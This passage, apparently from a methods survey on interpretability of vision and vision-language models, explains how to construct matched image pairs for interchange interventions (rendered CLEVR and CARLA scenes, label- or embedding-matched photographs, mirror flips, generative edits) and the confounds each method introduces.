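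A threshold of 100 visible pixels is low for work on tokens. The images measure 320 by 240 pixels, and resizing them to 224 by 224 for a vision transformer leaves an object at that threshold with about 65 pixels. A 16-by-16 patch has 256 pixels, so the object fills at most a quarter of one patch, and the patch's token mainly encodes whatever is in front of or behind the object. For interchange interventions, the experimenter should raise the threshold, which the generator allows.

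The scene file for a published CLEVR image doesn't record the lights or the exact camera position, so it isn't enough to redraw the image exactly. The generator can also save the complete Blender scene, but this option is off by default and the files can exceed 5 MB each. To make a pair, the experimenter turns the option on, opens the saved scene, changes one attribute of one object and renders again. Running the generator twice with the same seed and a different size is less reliable because the larger object may hide a neighbour. The layout then fails the visibility check, and the program has to place the objects again.

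### Counterfactual labels from the question program

Each CLEVR question comes with a small program that computes the answer from the scene's list of objects. For "How many red things are there?", the program selects the red objects and counts them. This program can serve as the high-level model, and running it on an edited list gives the counterfactual label without manual annotation.

Rendering also makes it easy to avoid label leakage. Suppose the network counts red objects, and the base scene contains a red cube, a red sphere and a green cylinder, so the answer is 2. The source scene has the same layout, but all three objects are blue, so the answer is 0. Moving the cube's colour from source to base should leave one red object, so the counterfactual label is 1, which matches neither original answer. The experimenter can also render the scene with a blue cube, a red sphere and a green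 cylinder, and compare the network's output on that image with its output after the swap.

Many edits leave the answer unchanged, and image pairs made with them inflate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Johnson and colleagues found that even long questions often have shortcuts. For instance, a question about the cube behind the cylinder may have the same answer for every cube in the scene. Running the program before rendering to find pairs with unchanged answers takes almost no time, whereas rendering each image took about four seconds on the graphics card mentioned in the documentation.

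### What else changes with the edit

Changing one entry in the scene file can alter pixels all over the image. If a red sphere turns blue next to a metal cylinder, the sphere's reflection in the cylinder turns blue too. This is physically correct, and it causes no problem when an experimenter replaces the state of the whole image. But if the experimenter replaces only the sphere's tokens, the network receives a blue sphere with a red reflection, a combination that no rendered scene would contain.

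Material is harder to isolate than colour. A sphere changed from rubber to metal reflects nearby objects, so its tokens may also encode those objects' colours. A swap meant to transfer "metal" could then also transfer the green of a neighbouring cube.

Enlarging an object also enlarges its shadow, makes it cover more patches and may hide part of a neighbour. Its centre rises too, because it still rests on the ground. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), which tests whether models keep each object's features together, controls how much objects overlap in CLEVR scenes by setting the camera's elevation and pitch. A high camera pointed steeply down reduces the overlap, but the shadows remain.

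Rendering also introduces noise. Blender estimates the brightness of each pixel from a limited number of random samples, and too few samples make the image grainy. The published CLEVR images used 512 samples, while the documentation recommends 64 for development. Because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, images rendered with 64 are about 2.8 times as noisy. Even with the same seed for both images, the noise can differ wherever the edit has changed the path of the light.

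A simple check is to subtract one image from the other and see how much of the difference lies outside the edited object. Colour edits among rubber objects should change little outside the object. Size edits will often change a lot, and a positive result may then reflect the changed shadow or a hidden neighbour rather than the object's size.

### EditCLEVR and its no-edit pairs

Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish (2026), in *EditCLEVR*, published 20,000 pairs of this kind, with three to six objects per scene. In an edited pair, exactly one attribute of exactly one object changes. Each pair comes with a mask for every object, which shows the pixels it covers, and a record of the edit. There are 11,000 pairs for training and validation and four test suites:

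- 3,000 pairs with ordinary edits, drawn like the training pairs
- 2,000 pairs without any edit
- 2,000 "hard distractor" pairs, in which another object has the same colour and shape as the edited one
- 2,000 pairs with shifted combinations, in which cubes and cylinders exchange the colours they had in training

The benchmark measures how a model's representations change between the two images and what a probe can decode from those representations. It does not swap any representations, so it cannot show whether a network uses them.

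For most of the models, the vector $z_j$ for object $j$ is the average of the image features inside that object's mask, scaled to length 1. One measure is the edited object's share of all movement in the scene. Another, on the no-edit pairs, is the average distance

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert z_j - z'_j \rVert$$

where $n$ is the number of objects and $z'_j$ is the vector from the second image. The two images in a no-edit pair show the same objects in the same positions but come from different renderer seeds. Any movement is therefore unrelated to the concepts, and an edit has to move a representation further than this before the movement means anything.

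The strictest score uses linear probes for colour, material, size and shape. A pair passes only if the probes predict every attribute of the second image correctly and their predictions for the two images differ only by the actual edit.

| Model | Edited object's share of movement | Edited object moves most | Drift without an edit | Strict score, ordinary edits | Strict score, shifted combinations |
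|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, true masks | 0.386 | 0.905 | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.135 |
| DINOv2, true masks | 0.381 | 0.833 | 0.230 | 0.634 | 0.044 |
| SigLIP 2, true masks | 0.377 | 0.841 | 0.270 | 0.862 | 0.123 |
| Slot Attention | 0.437 | 0.573 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| DINOSAUR | 0.374 | 0.799 | 0.116 | 0.640 | 0.021 |
| DINO, masks from DINOSAUR | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.009 |

DINO, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 are pretrained vision transformers. Slot Attention and DINOSAUR must find the objects themselves. The last column covers only the 327 pairs in which the edit changes the colour or shape of a cube or cylinder, because spheres appeared in all eight colours in training.

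With true masks, the edited object accounts for about 38% of the movement. If all objects moved equally, its share would average about 24% in scenes of three to six objects. The edited object therefore has more than an equal share, but more than 60% of the movement is in unedited objects. Reflections, shadows and self-attention may each cause some of the movement in those objects.

Drift probably also contributes. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.24 is an angle of about 14 degrees, which is large for two pictures meant to show the same thing. Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish list the objects' positions and attributes as unchanged but do not mention the lights or camera, so the drift may include more than grain. They report distances for the no-edit pairs but only shares for the edited ones, so one cannot be subtracted from the other.

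Low drift is not useful by itself. DINOSAUR, in the last row, has the lowest drift in the table, but its vector for the edited object moves no more than the others. Its masks include many pixels from outside the object, so each vector is closer to an average over the surroundings, which is stable but contains little information about the object.

The hard distractors made almost no difference (SigLIP 2 scored 0.864 on them), but the shifted combinations made a very large difference. The three pretrained transformers had not been trained on CLEVR, so the shift was relative to the probes' training data. Probes that had learned colour from one set of cubes often failed on cubes in other colours, or misread another attribute. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also learns from a limited set of combinations, and unseen ones can distort its results in a similar way.

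No-edit pairs would be a useful control for interchange interventions too. The counterfactual label for such a pair is the base image's label. If swapping a site between the two renders often changes the output, the swap is disturbing the network for reasons unrelated to any concept. A good score on this control does not show that the site encodes a concept.

### Swapping states between rendered scenes

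In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) carried out interchange interventions on rendered pairs to find which parts of a vision-language model determine whether it answers "left" or "right", "above" or "below", and "front" or "back". The published CLEVR images contain no pairs in which two objects trade places and everything else stays the same, so the researchers adapted the generator and rendered 300 pairs for each of the three relations.

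Both objects in a scene have the same shape and material and differ only in colour. Trading their places therefore has the same effect as trading their colours. The outlines stay where they were, and so, for the most part, do the shadows, which avoids most of the side effects of moving an object. (Mirroring a finished image would also exchange left and right, but it would reverse the lighting and background too.)

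The study replaced the output of one attention head at a time. Attention heads are the parallel units within a layer that move information between tokens. If $L$ is the model's preference for the source image's answer over the base image's answer, the effect of a replacement is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{base}}}{L_{\text{source}} - L_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model favors the source answer as strongly as it does on the source image. Stöhr and colleagues used each image once as base and once as source, varied the order of the objects in the question, and kept only pairs where the model answered correctly on both images. They also turned off image tiling so that both runs had the same number of image tokens.

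Hardly any single head in the vision encoder had an effect, although replacing the encoder's entire output gave values of 0.98 to 1.0, so the information was evidently spread over many heads. In the language part of the models, a few heads had large effects. Disabling the most influential head in Gemma3-4B, the top 7 in Ministral3-3B or the top 12 in InternVL3.5-4B typically removed at least 90% of the preference for the right answer. These make up at most about 1% of the heads.

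Like all minimal pairs, these are open to label leakage, because a head that carries the word "left" scores as well as one that carries the positions of the objects. Pairs like the counting example would solve this problem, whereas balancing the answers only rules out heads that always favour one word.

Stöhr and colleagues also ran the same test on flat shapes and on photographs of real objects, so their study gives some idea of what rendering adds. The same heads mattered for all three kinds of image. For left and right in InternVL, disabling 10 or 11 heads was enough with flat shapes, but it took 25 with rendered scenes and 27 with photographs, so the rendered scenes were clearly the better guide to photographs. For above and below, it took 11 to 14 heads with flat shapes, 12 with rendered scenes and 22 with photographs, so the rendered scenes were not a better guide there.

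Ministral made more mistakes on flat shapes than on the rendered objects, possibly because its training data contained few such pictures. An experimenter who keeps only correctly answered pairs would then lose more of the flat ones. Testing "in front of" and "behind" also requires a scene with depth.

### Driving scenes from a simulator

CLEVR objects are still very plain. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to create sets of street scenes that differ in one concept. The town, the weather and the camera are settings in the simulator, so it can show the same street with and without a pedestrian. There are two sets for each of four concepts:

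- presence: whether there is a pedestrian, or a traffic barrel
- count: zero to four pedestrians, or barrels
- spatial relationship: which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is walking on
- orientation: whether a pedestrian, or a bicycle, is heading left or right

The object appears at distances from 5 to 50 metres, with 500 images for each value of the concept at each distance. Theodoridis and colleagues left out the roadside pedestrian at 5 metres because the pedestrian would have been outside the picture. They also used night scenes only for the blinkers, and left out sunsets for the blinkers, because the light was hard to see.

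They trained linear probes on every layer of six small vision-language models, two of which are versions of the same model. For most sets, the training images came from eight maps and the test images from another, so a probe could not succeed by memorising a street. Presence was almost perfectly readable at 5 to 20 metres from the middle or late layers of the vision encoder onwards, but less so further away. At 30 metres, a pedestrian measures 49 by 92 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 image. The active blinker was barely readable from the encoder's averaged tokens but became readable within one or two middle layers of the language part. The pedestrian's direction was never easy to read there, and the models' answers about it were close to chance.

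Some models failed even though the information was present. At 5 metres, a probe on the last layer of InternVL3.5 identified the active blinker in 99.9% of images, while the model was right in 50%. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which the probe fails too. Many of these pairs are therefore unusable for interchange interventions, since the network should get both images right.

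Theodoridis and colleagues added the probes' directions to the models' internal states to see whether the descriptions changed, for example from one pedestrian to two. This worked in 94 to 100% of valid cases for presence. For the number of pedestrians, the success rate ranged from 98% in one model to 8% in DriveFusionQA, a model tuned for driving. The test was lenient, because a case counted as a success if any one of five strengths produced the change and left the rest of the description accurate. The results are evidence that the models use these directions. They don't show that the models use the particular values that arise from another image, because the study did not swap states between images.

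The images still look artificial, and Qwen3-VL described one as "a screenshot from a video game". This does not confound the comparison, because both images in a pair look that way, but a model may process game-like images differently from real street scenes. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore tried the probes on real photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset. The probes detected pedestrians in 82 to 98% of 168 photographs and got the count right in 62 to 90% of 52. These results are encouraging for presence but less so for count. They did no such check for blinkers or orientation.

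Rendered scenes add depth, overlap, shadows and reflections that flat shapes lack, while the experimenter still knows what is in the picture. They are better for testing whether a result holds under those complications, though flat shapes are better for isolating a single property. Both offer little variety. Theodoridis and colleagues used only four concepts because such sets are hard to produce in large numbers, and every new concept needs suitable 3D models or a setting in the simulator. For testing whether a network distinguishes a husky from a malamute, finding photographs of both is far easier than rendering them.

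## Photographs matched by label, by embedding or by reflection

A large collection of photographs contains many huskies and malamutes, but rarely two pictures that differ only in breed. The experimenter has to choose which husky to pair with which malamute, and the simplest way is to use the collection's existing annotations.

### Pairs that share every label but one

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, used such annotations to study two vision-language models, BLIP and LLaVA-1.5. Their method, NOTICE, pairs photographs whose labels differ in one element. They applied it to three datasets:

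- SVO-Probes has more than 48,000 pairs of an image and a description, each with a subject, a verb and an object. Two photographs form a pair if they share two of the three, such as "puppy, lying, grass" and "goat, lying, grass".
- MIT-States has about 53,000 photographs, each with a noun and a state. The noun stays the same and the state changes, for instance from a modern building to an ancient one.
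- FER-2013 has 35,887 greyscale faces of 48 by 48 pixels, each with one of seven emotions. A pair consists of two faces with different emotions.

Each pair has a question with two answer options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" For MIT-States, Golovanevsky and colleagues took the wrong answer from the same category as the right one (colour, shape or texture) and used word embeddings to avoid near-synonyms. For the faces, they took it from an opposing group of emotions.

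BLIP answered 16.1% of these questions correctly on SVO-Probes, 44.6% on MIT-States and 66.1% on the faces, while LLaVA scored 40.9%, 67.8% and 79.3%. Answers had to match exactly, including capitals and verb endings, and guessing between the two words would give about 50%, so many failures were probably due to wording. The experiments used 500 questions per task that BLIP had answered correctly, half of which listed the right answer first. The SVO-Probes results therefore apply only to the roughly one in six questions for which BLIP produced exactly the expected word.

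### Swapping at the words of the question

In the puppy and goat example, the goat photograph is the base image and the puppy photograph is the source. The experimenters run the model on the goat photograph and replace part of its state at the word "puppy" in the question with the corresponding part from the puppy run. If this makes the answer "puppy" more likely, the replaced part carried information about the animal. Golovanevsky and colleagues did this first for whole modules at each layer and then for single attention heads.

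Because the question is the same in both runs, the word "puppy" has the same position in both. The photographs therefore don't have to line up patch by patch, but the swap shows only where information from the image has reached the text, not which image tokens hold it.

In BLIP, text tokens attend to the image through separate cross-attention heads. One of these heads, in layer 3, had a large effect in all three tasks, and its attention links a noun to the image patches that show it. LLaVA puts image and text tokens in one sequence. Swaps at the answer word had almost no effect in LLaVA, changing the gap between the two answers' scores by at most 0.016 on average. Swaps at the marker that opens the model's reply changed the gap by up to 0.4 on average.

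Like minimal pairs, these photograph pairs are open to label leakage, especially at that marker, which comes just before the answer.

### The comparison with noise and inpainting

Earlier work on BLIP added Gaussian noise to the image's embedding instead of using a second photograph. Golovanevsky and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that MLPs in the middle layers had large effects with photograph pairs, while only the last layer's MLP stood out with noise.

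They also made second images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by giving it the original photograph, a mask over the part to change and a prompt with the new subject, verb and object. It redrew the masked part, for example changing a man sitting on sand to a man sitting on a chair. The pattern across layers closely resembled the one from the photograph pairs. Some generated images had faults such as extra fingers, and results were better for simple words like "grass" than for "meadow".

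Golovanevsky and colleagues compare the heat maps by eye, without measuring how well they agree. They also argue that the photograph pairs must be better because earlier studies of language models had found the middle layers important. Those studies make the noise result suspicious but do not prove it wrong. The agreement with inpainting is more convincing because an inpainted image keeps most of the original background. If differences in background had produced the pattern in the photograph pairs, the pattern should have changed with inpainting.

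*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study of four model families, still uses noise to create the corrupted run. It adds noise of three standard deviations to every image token, which is enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

### Whether the background matters

Label matching assumes that differences outside the labels do little harm. Golovanevsky and colleagues justify this by calling the image encoders "robust to minor variations to the context of an object". They cite *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023), but its results suggest the opposite.

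Vilas and colleagues measured how often the correct class ranked first for a patch's token in the last layer of a vision transformer. For patches on the object, the rate was 71.9%, but it fell to 44.7% when they removed the background tokens from the input. For background patches, the rate was 38.7% when they removed the object. The network therefore uses the background to recognise the object, and can often identify the class from the background alone.

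The same researchers later tested two vision-language models on objects shown in their original scene and on plain grey (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026, *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*). LLaVA-1.5-13B identified 62% of objects with the scene and 71% without it, while InternVL3.5-14B identified 91% with it and 76% without it. Even for patches entirely inside the object, the cosine similarity between the states with and without the scene averaged only 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL, where identical states would give 1. Replacing a scene with grey changes an image more than swapping one lawn for another, so the states from two ordinary photographs may differ less.

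In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in 20 other natural-looking settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, with drops ranging from almost zero for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editor may also have altered some of the objects, which would exaggerate the background's effect. In ordinary ImageNet photographs, Agarwal and colleagues attributed only 9.1% of CLIP's errors to the background and 46.6% to confusion between similar classes.

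Pose, framing and light can matter more than the background. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) changed only the rendering settings of 3D scenes and recorded several models' scores for how well the images matched their descriptions. Moving the camera from overhead to eye level shifted the CLIP scores by 21 to 39%. Focal length and resolution each shifted them by roughly 7 to 20%, and the background by about 10%. Brighter or darker lighting also had a large effect. A puppy seen from above and a goat seen at eye level may therefore be a worse-matched pair than a puppy on a lawn and a goat in a meadow.

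Over 500 pairs, random differences of this kind mostly add noise to the result, but differences that correlate with the label do not average out. If the goats tend to stand on hillsides and the puppies to appear in close-up, swapping a puppy for a goat usually also moves the camera back. Some labels make such differences unavoidable. Changing "lying" to "running" changes the animal's posture, and two faces with different emotions usually belong to different people.

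NOTICE is therefore better at finding where image information enters the text than at showing that a head carries "goat" rather than "animal on a hillside". Swapping states between two photographs with the same labels, such as photographs of two different puppies lying on grass, would be a useful control, similar to the no-edit pairs in EditCLEVR.

### Matching by embedding distance

With many photographs of each kind, the experimenter can look for partners that resemble each other in more than their labels. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, asked whether the change from 2 to 3 corresponds to the same direction in a model's embedding for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. They needed pairs within each image type that differed in little besides the number. Nobody had annotated properties such as stroke width, so they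 used the encoder under study to find these pairs.

Let $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ be the embeddings of $n$ images that show a 2, and $e'_1, \ldots, e'_n$ those of $n$ images of the same type that show a 3. A matching $\pi$ gives each 2 a different 3. Sonthalia and colleagues choose the one with the smallest total distance, which is known as an assignment problem:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert e_k - e'_{\pi(k)} \rVert_2$$

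Suppose each embedding is a single number. The images of 2s have embeddings 0, 3 and 10, and the images of 3s have embeddings 2, 5 and 12. The closest pair is the 2 with embedding 3 and the 3 with embedding 2, at a distance of 1. But matching them first leaves 0 to be matched with 5 and 10 with 12, for a total distance of 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. Matching 0 with 2, 3 with 5 and 10 with 12 gives a total of 6, the smallest possible.

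For each matched pair, the study then computes the cosine similarity between the displacement from the 2 to the 3 and the average displacement of the other pairs. The mean of these similarities is the direction consistency, which is 1 if all pairs move in the same direction. The best matching in the example scores 1 because every displacement is +2. The first matching has displacements of +5, −1 and +2 and scores 1/3. To test whether a direction carries over from one image type to another, the study compares the displacements in one type with the average displacement in the other.

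Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 encoders, including CLIP models, DINO models and networks trained on class labels, with 100 images for each number in each image type. They found a direction for the change from 2 to 3 within every image type in every encoder. The direction carried over from one image type to another in 46.9% of 552 cases (12 ordered pairs of the four types in each of the 46 encoders). It carried over for all 12 pairs in a CLIP model but for only 4 in a vision transformer trained on class labels.

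Across all ten concepts, the rates were 99.1% within types and 52.2% between types. The change from dog to horse almost always carried over (99.3%), but the change from dry to wet rarely did (18.3%).

### The encoder chooses its own pairs

Matching photographs by embedding is circular, because the embedding whose structure is being studied also determines which images count as similar. Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge assuming that embedding distance reflects similarity in the other concepts, and they call their pairs approximate.

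For their main question, the circularity does less damage than one might expect. The average displacement is the same for every matching:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(e'_{\pi(k)} - e_k\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e'_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e_k$$

In the example it is 2 for both matchings. The choice of partners therefore cannot bias the direction that the study transfers from one image type to another, but it does affect how widely the individual displacements scatter around that direction. Matching tends to shorten the displacements and so raises the consistency score. The random baseline uses unmatched pairs, so its score is not raised in this way.

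The result within image types is weaker for this reason. Even without matching, displacements from 2s to 3s agree to some extent whenever the average 2 and the average 3 have different embeddings. The result between types is more informative because matching can strengthen an existing agreement between two directions but can hardly create one.

The circularity would matter more in an interchange intervention, because each pair counts separately. Sonthalia and colleagues only compared embeddings and did not swap any states. If the final embedding ignores stroke width, the matching may pair a thick 2 with a thin 3. A swap at an early layer, which still encodes stroke width, would then transfer the thinness along with the digit.

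Images can have similar embeddings despite much larger differences. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests whether encoders can identify the one view of four that contradicts the others. The encoder's answer is the view whose embedding is least similar to the rest, and chance is 25%. Of nine CLIP encoders, none got more than 21.7% of 1,000 questions right, and when the contradiction was a swap, none got more than 9.9%. Presumably the change of viewpoint affects the embedding more than the contradiction does. Matching scenes by such an embedding could easily produce pairs with different contents and similar camera angles.

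There is also no single ranking of images by similarity. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a car, whose best match changes depending on whether the criterion is the car's model, its colour and lighting, its pose or the background. Matching with a different encoder from the one under test would avoid circularity, though the second encoder may miss the same differences. It is safer to annotate the most important properties and match on the annotations.

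### Mirror images

Flipping a photograph horizontally produces a second image with the same objects, lighting and background. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* uses such pairs to study questions such as where one object is in relation to another. It flips photographs for which the answer is "left" or "right" and reverses the answer, so the new image needs no annotation.

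Reflection works only for concepts that depend on left and right, such as an object's position, its relation to a neighbour or the direction in which a person is walking. It does not change colour, number, material, identity or whether one object is in front of another. It also reverses writing and clock faces, which can matter if the question concerns them.

A flip also moves every object to different patches. On a grid with 16 columns, numbered from 0, a cup in column 2 moves to column 13. The study avoids matching patches by replacing the states of all image tokens, all words of the question or the last token. When it replaced the states of the words at every layer, 91.4% of the answers about relations followed the words rather than the unchanged image tokens. For recognition, where the pairs were different photographs with the same question (such as "What is the person holding?"), 96.7%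 followed the image.

For questions about a single object's position, none of the answers about drawn shapes followed the replaced words, but 89.9% of those about photographs did. The study suggests that photographs are more cluttered, so the model first has to find the object. But the pairs were also made differently, with drawn shapes moved between four positions and photographs only flipped. Flipping the drawn shapes as well would show which difference matters.

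Flipping an image mirrors the content of each patch, the position that the vision encoder assigns to that content, and the order in which the tokens reach the language part of the model. To separate these changes, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, left the pixels alone and gave each patch in the vision encoder the position code of its mirror column. This alone produced the same answer as a real flip in 84 to 93% of 383 left-right questions. Mirroring the positions in the language part changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been correct on both images.

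The vision encoder's position code evidently matters most, but the high percentages make the effect look more specific than it is. Because there are only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the expected one. Shifting the position code by half the grid, which does not mirror anything, also reversed 78 to 84% of the answers that had been correct on both images.

Rearranging the objects avoids some side effects of flipping the image, such as reversed writing, but someone has to set up the objects and take the pictures. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) uses pairs in which two objects swap positions. Some of these pairs come from What'sUp, a set of photographs that shows the same objects in several arrangements.

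### What the correct-answer filter removes

The Pathways study kept only pairs where the model answered correctly on both images. For the main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, this removed 31 of 990 pairs for relations and 138 of 1,908 for the position of a single object, so the results cover nearly all the eligible photographs. Cui and colleagues applied the same rule to five models and a different set of questions. For questions about above and below, they flipped the photographs upside down.

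| Model | Left-right questions kept, of 383 | Up-down questions kept, of 267 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 186 | 88 |
| InternVL3-2B | 244 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 327 | 173 |
| InternVL3-8B | 335 | 162 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 344 | 196 |

Every model lost a larger share of the up-down questions. One likely reason is that upside-down photographs are unusual, whereas a mirrored street or kitchen usually looks ordinary.

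The smallest Qwen model answered "left" to 71% of the left-right questions, although "left" was correct for only 48%. A model that always answers "left" is right about only one image in each flipped pair, so the filter removes all its pairs. The filter therefore excludes cases in which a model defaults to one answer, and a finding about how Qwen2.5-VL-3B distinguishes left from right applies to about half of the questions. The filter also makes models harder to compare, because it leaves a different set of pairs for each one.

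Some guesses still pass, because a model that picks at random between two answers is right on both images in a quarter of the pairs.

### Noise, black and white images

The Pathways study also ran the model on images without any content (random noise, a black image and a white image) and replaced the states of the question's words, at every layer, with those from the run on the real photograph. The table shows the percentage of answers that then followed the inserted states, beside the result for pairs of real photographs.

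| Task | Second photograph | Noise | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 3.3 | 81.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Relations | 91.4 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 94.7 |
| Position of one object | 89.9 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 96.1 |

The kind of empty image made little difference, except that noise did somewhat worse for recognition. Using a real image instead of an empty one made a large difference. The model relies on the information in the replaced words when the base image is empty, but when the image shows another object, it names that object and almost always ignores that information.

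Experiments with empty images therefore show what a model can do when the image contains no competing answer, but the model may behave differently in ordinary use. This is another reason to distrust the noise results for BLIP. The unnaturalness of noise cannot be the whole problem, since a plain black image leads to the same fallback. A base image with real content avoids this problem, but for most concepts no photograph exists that differs from the source in that concept alone, so researchers have to make one.

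## Generative edits of photographs

A generative image editor can make the second image of a pair from a single photograph. Given a street scene with a red car, it returns the same street with a blue car, and the experimenter uses one picture as the base image and the other as the source. Most objects stay where they were, so most patches still correspond. But the editor generates at least part of the new picture from what it learned about pictures in general, rather than by changing a single entry in a scene file, so more may change than the colour of the car.

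### Inpainting and instruction editing

In inpainting, the experimenter supplies the photograph, a mask over the pixels to replace, and a short description such as "a blue car". Many inpainting models are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in small steps. A typical one works like this:

1. An encoder compresses the photograph into a coarser grid. In Stable Diffusion, each cell of the grid holds four numbers and covers 8 by 8 pixels.
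2. The editor replaces the cells under the mask with random noise.
3. It removes the noise over a few dozen steps. The description and the cells around the mask both influence what takes its place.
4. A decoder turns the whole grid back into pixels.

In instruction editing, the experimenter supplies the photograph and a sentence such as "make the car blue", without a mask. The editor then generates a complete new picture, using the original as a guide. It has learned from many edited pictures what to change and what to leave alone, but nothing in the procedure forces it to copy the rest of the original.

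Some studies combine a mask with an instruction. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) laid a transparent red mask over an object and told Nano Banana 2, Google's image editor, to remove only what the mask covered. The mask only guides the edit, because the editor still generates the whole picture.

A generative edit can introduce unwanted changes at several points. Compression alone loses detail, because it reduces a 512 by 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to a grid of 16,384. Even pixels far from the mask may therefore change slightly.

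The editor also fills a gap with whatever usually belongs there. In one of Wen and colleagues' scenes, removing a television also removed the pink glow of its LED light from the wall. The glow would disappear in a real room too, but the two pictures now differ in lighting as well as in the television. Wen and colleagues excluded masks that covered more than 30% of the picture, because editors tend to invent content when filling gaps that large.

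The edit can also change parts of the image outside the target. A mask made of 8-pixel cells cannot follow the outline of a hand exactly, and an instruction editor may recolour the car next to the intended one.

Generated pixels may be smoother than a camera's or have a different grain. If the other image in each pair is an untouched photograph, this difference always changes along with the concept.

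### How much editors change beyond the request

Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*, measured unrequested changes in 11 editors. They used drawn shapes, because a request such as "recolour the triangle to this exact cyan" then has a single correct result that a program can compare pixel by pixel. The benchmark has 1,920 problems from 20 kinds of edit. The score for a picture is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{CE}{CE + IE + IP}$$

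where $CE$ is the number of pixels that should have changed and have the right new colour, $IE$ is the number that should have changed and do not have it, and $IP$ is the number that should have stayed the same but did not. Xu and colleagues average the score over 11 levels of tolerance for small colour differences.

The best editor, Nano Banana 2, scored 17.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 16.3%. The best score was 30.4% for recolouring an object and 50.6% for removing one. The pictures may look better than they scored. Suppose an editor recolours a 100 by 100 pixel square perfectly but also alters 2% of the other pixels on a 1,024 by 1,024 canvas. It has 10,000 correct pixels and about 20,800 wrong ones, so it scores 32%.

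Xu and colleagues' second measure, which is more useful for making image pairs, divides the number of pixels that visibly changed by the number that should have changed. The editors' median ratios ranged from about 1 to 8 for targets of at least 256 by 256 pixels, and from about 50 to 1,400 for targets smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. With a target of 700 pixels, a ratio of 1,400 means that almost the entire canvas changed. Small targets are therefore a poor choice for edited pairs, even though they cover conveniently few tokens.

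Nano Banana 2 left only 13.6% of pixels outside the target exactly unchanged in pictures with standard colours, and 0.9% in pictures with unusual colours. Most of the changes may be too small to see, but they occur in every patch of the network's input.

Editors may do better on photographs, which probably make up more of their training data than flat shapes do. But photographs are full of texture, and replacing a plain background with stripes lowered Nano Banana 2's score from 21.9% to 10.8%.

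### V-SEAM

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) uses inpainting to study two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 7B and InstructBLIP 7B. It takes 12,647 yes-or-no questions about photographs from the GQA dataset and edits the photographs at three levels.

| Level | Example question | Rewritten question | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute (colour, material) | Is the chair made of wood? | Is the chair made of metal? | 2,800 |
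| Object (animals, vehicles, indoor items) | Is there a chair in this picture? | Is there a table in this picture? | 4,902 |
| Relation (position, action) | Is the person riding the horse? | Is the person feeding the horse? | 4,945 |

GPT-4o rewrote each question, guided by examples that Wang and colleagues had written by hand. The segmentation model SAM then outlined the object to be changed, and the inpainting model PowerPaint repainted it to match the rewritten question. Wang and colleagues inspected the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed something outside the object.

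In the interchange intervention, the edited photograph is the base image and the original is the source. At one layer at a time, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the attention module or of the MLP, the small network that transforms each token separately. They did this for image tokens and for the words of the question, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{edited}}$$

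Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for that answer. The measure ranks layers by how much they matter, but it is not divided by the difference between the two photographs, so it does not show what share of that difference each layer accounts for.

Wang and colleagues conclude that LLaVA and InstructBLIP both process the image in layers 0 to 5, connect it with the text in layers 6 to 15, and rely mainly on the question after that. Information about objects reached the text earlier than information about attributes and relations. At the last token of the question, the most influential attention module was in layer 16 in LLaVA and layer 13 in InstructBLIP. The most influential MLPs were in later layers, 18 and 23 respectively. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that attention retrieves the evidence and the MLPs then determine the answer.

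The way the pairs were selected weakens these results. Wang and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly on the original photograph and gave a different answer on the edited one. If the edit worked, the new answer is right, and the rule is equivalent to the usual filter, which requires correct answers on both images. But if the edit failed, or produced an odd-looking chair that confused the model, the new answer is a mistake and the pair still passes. Restoring the original state then corrects the mistake, and this counts as an effect of the concept.

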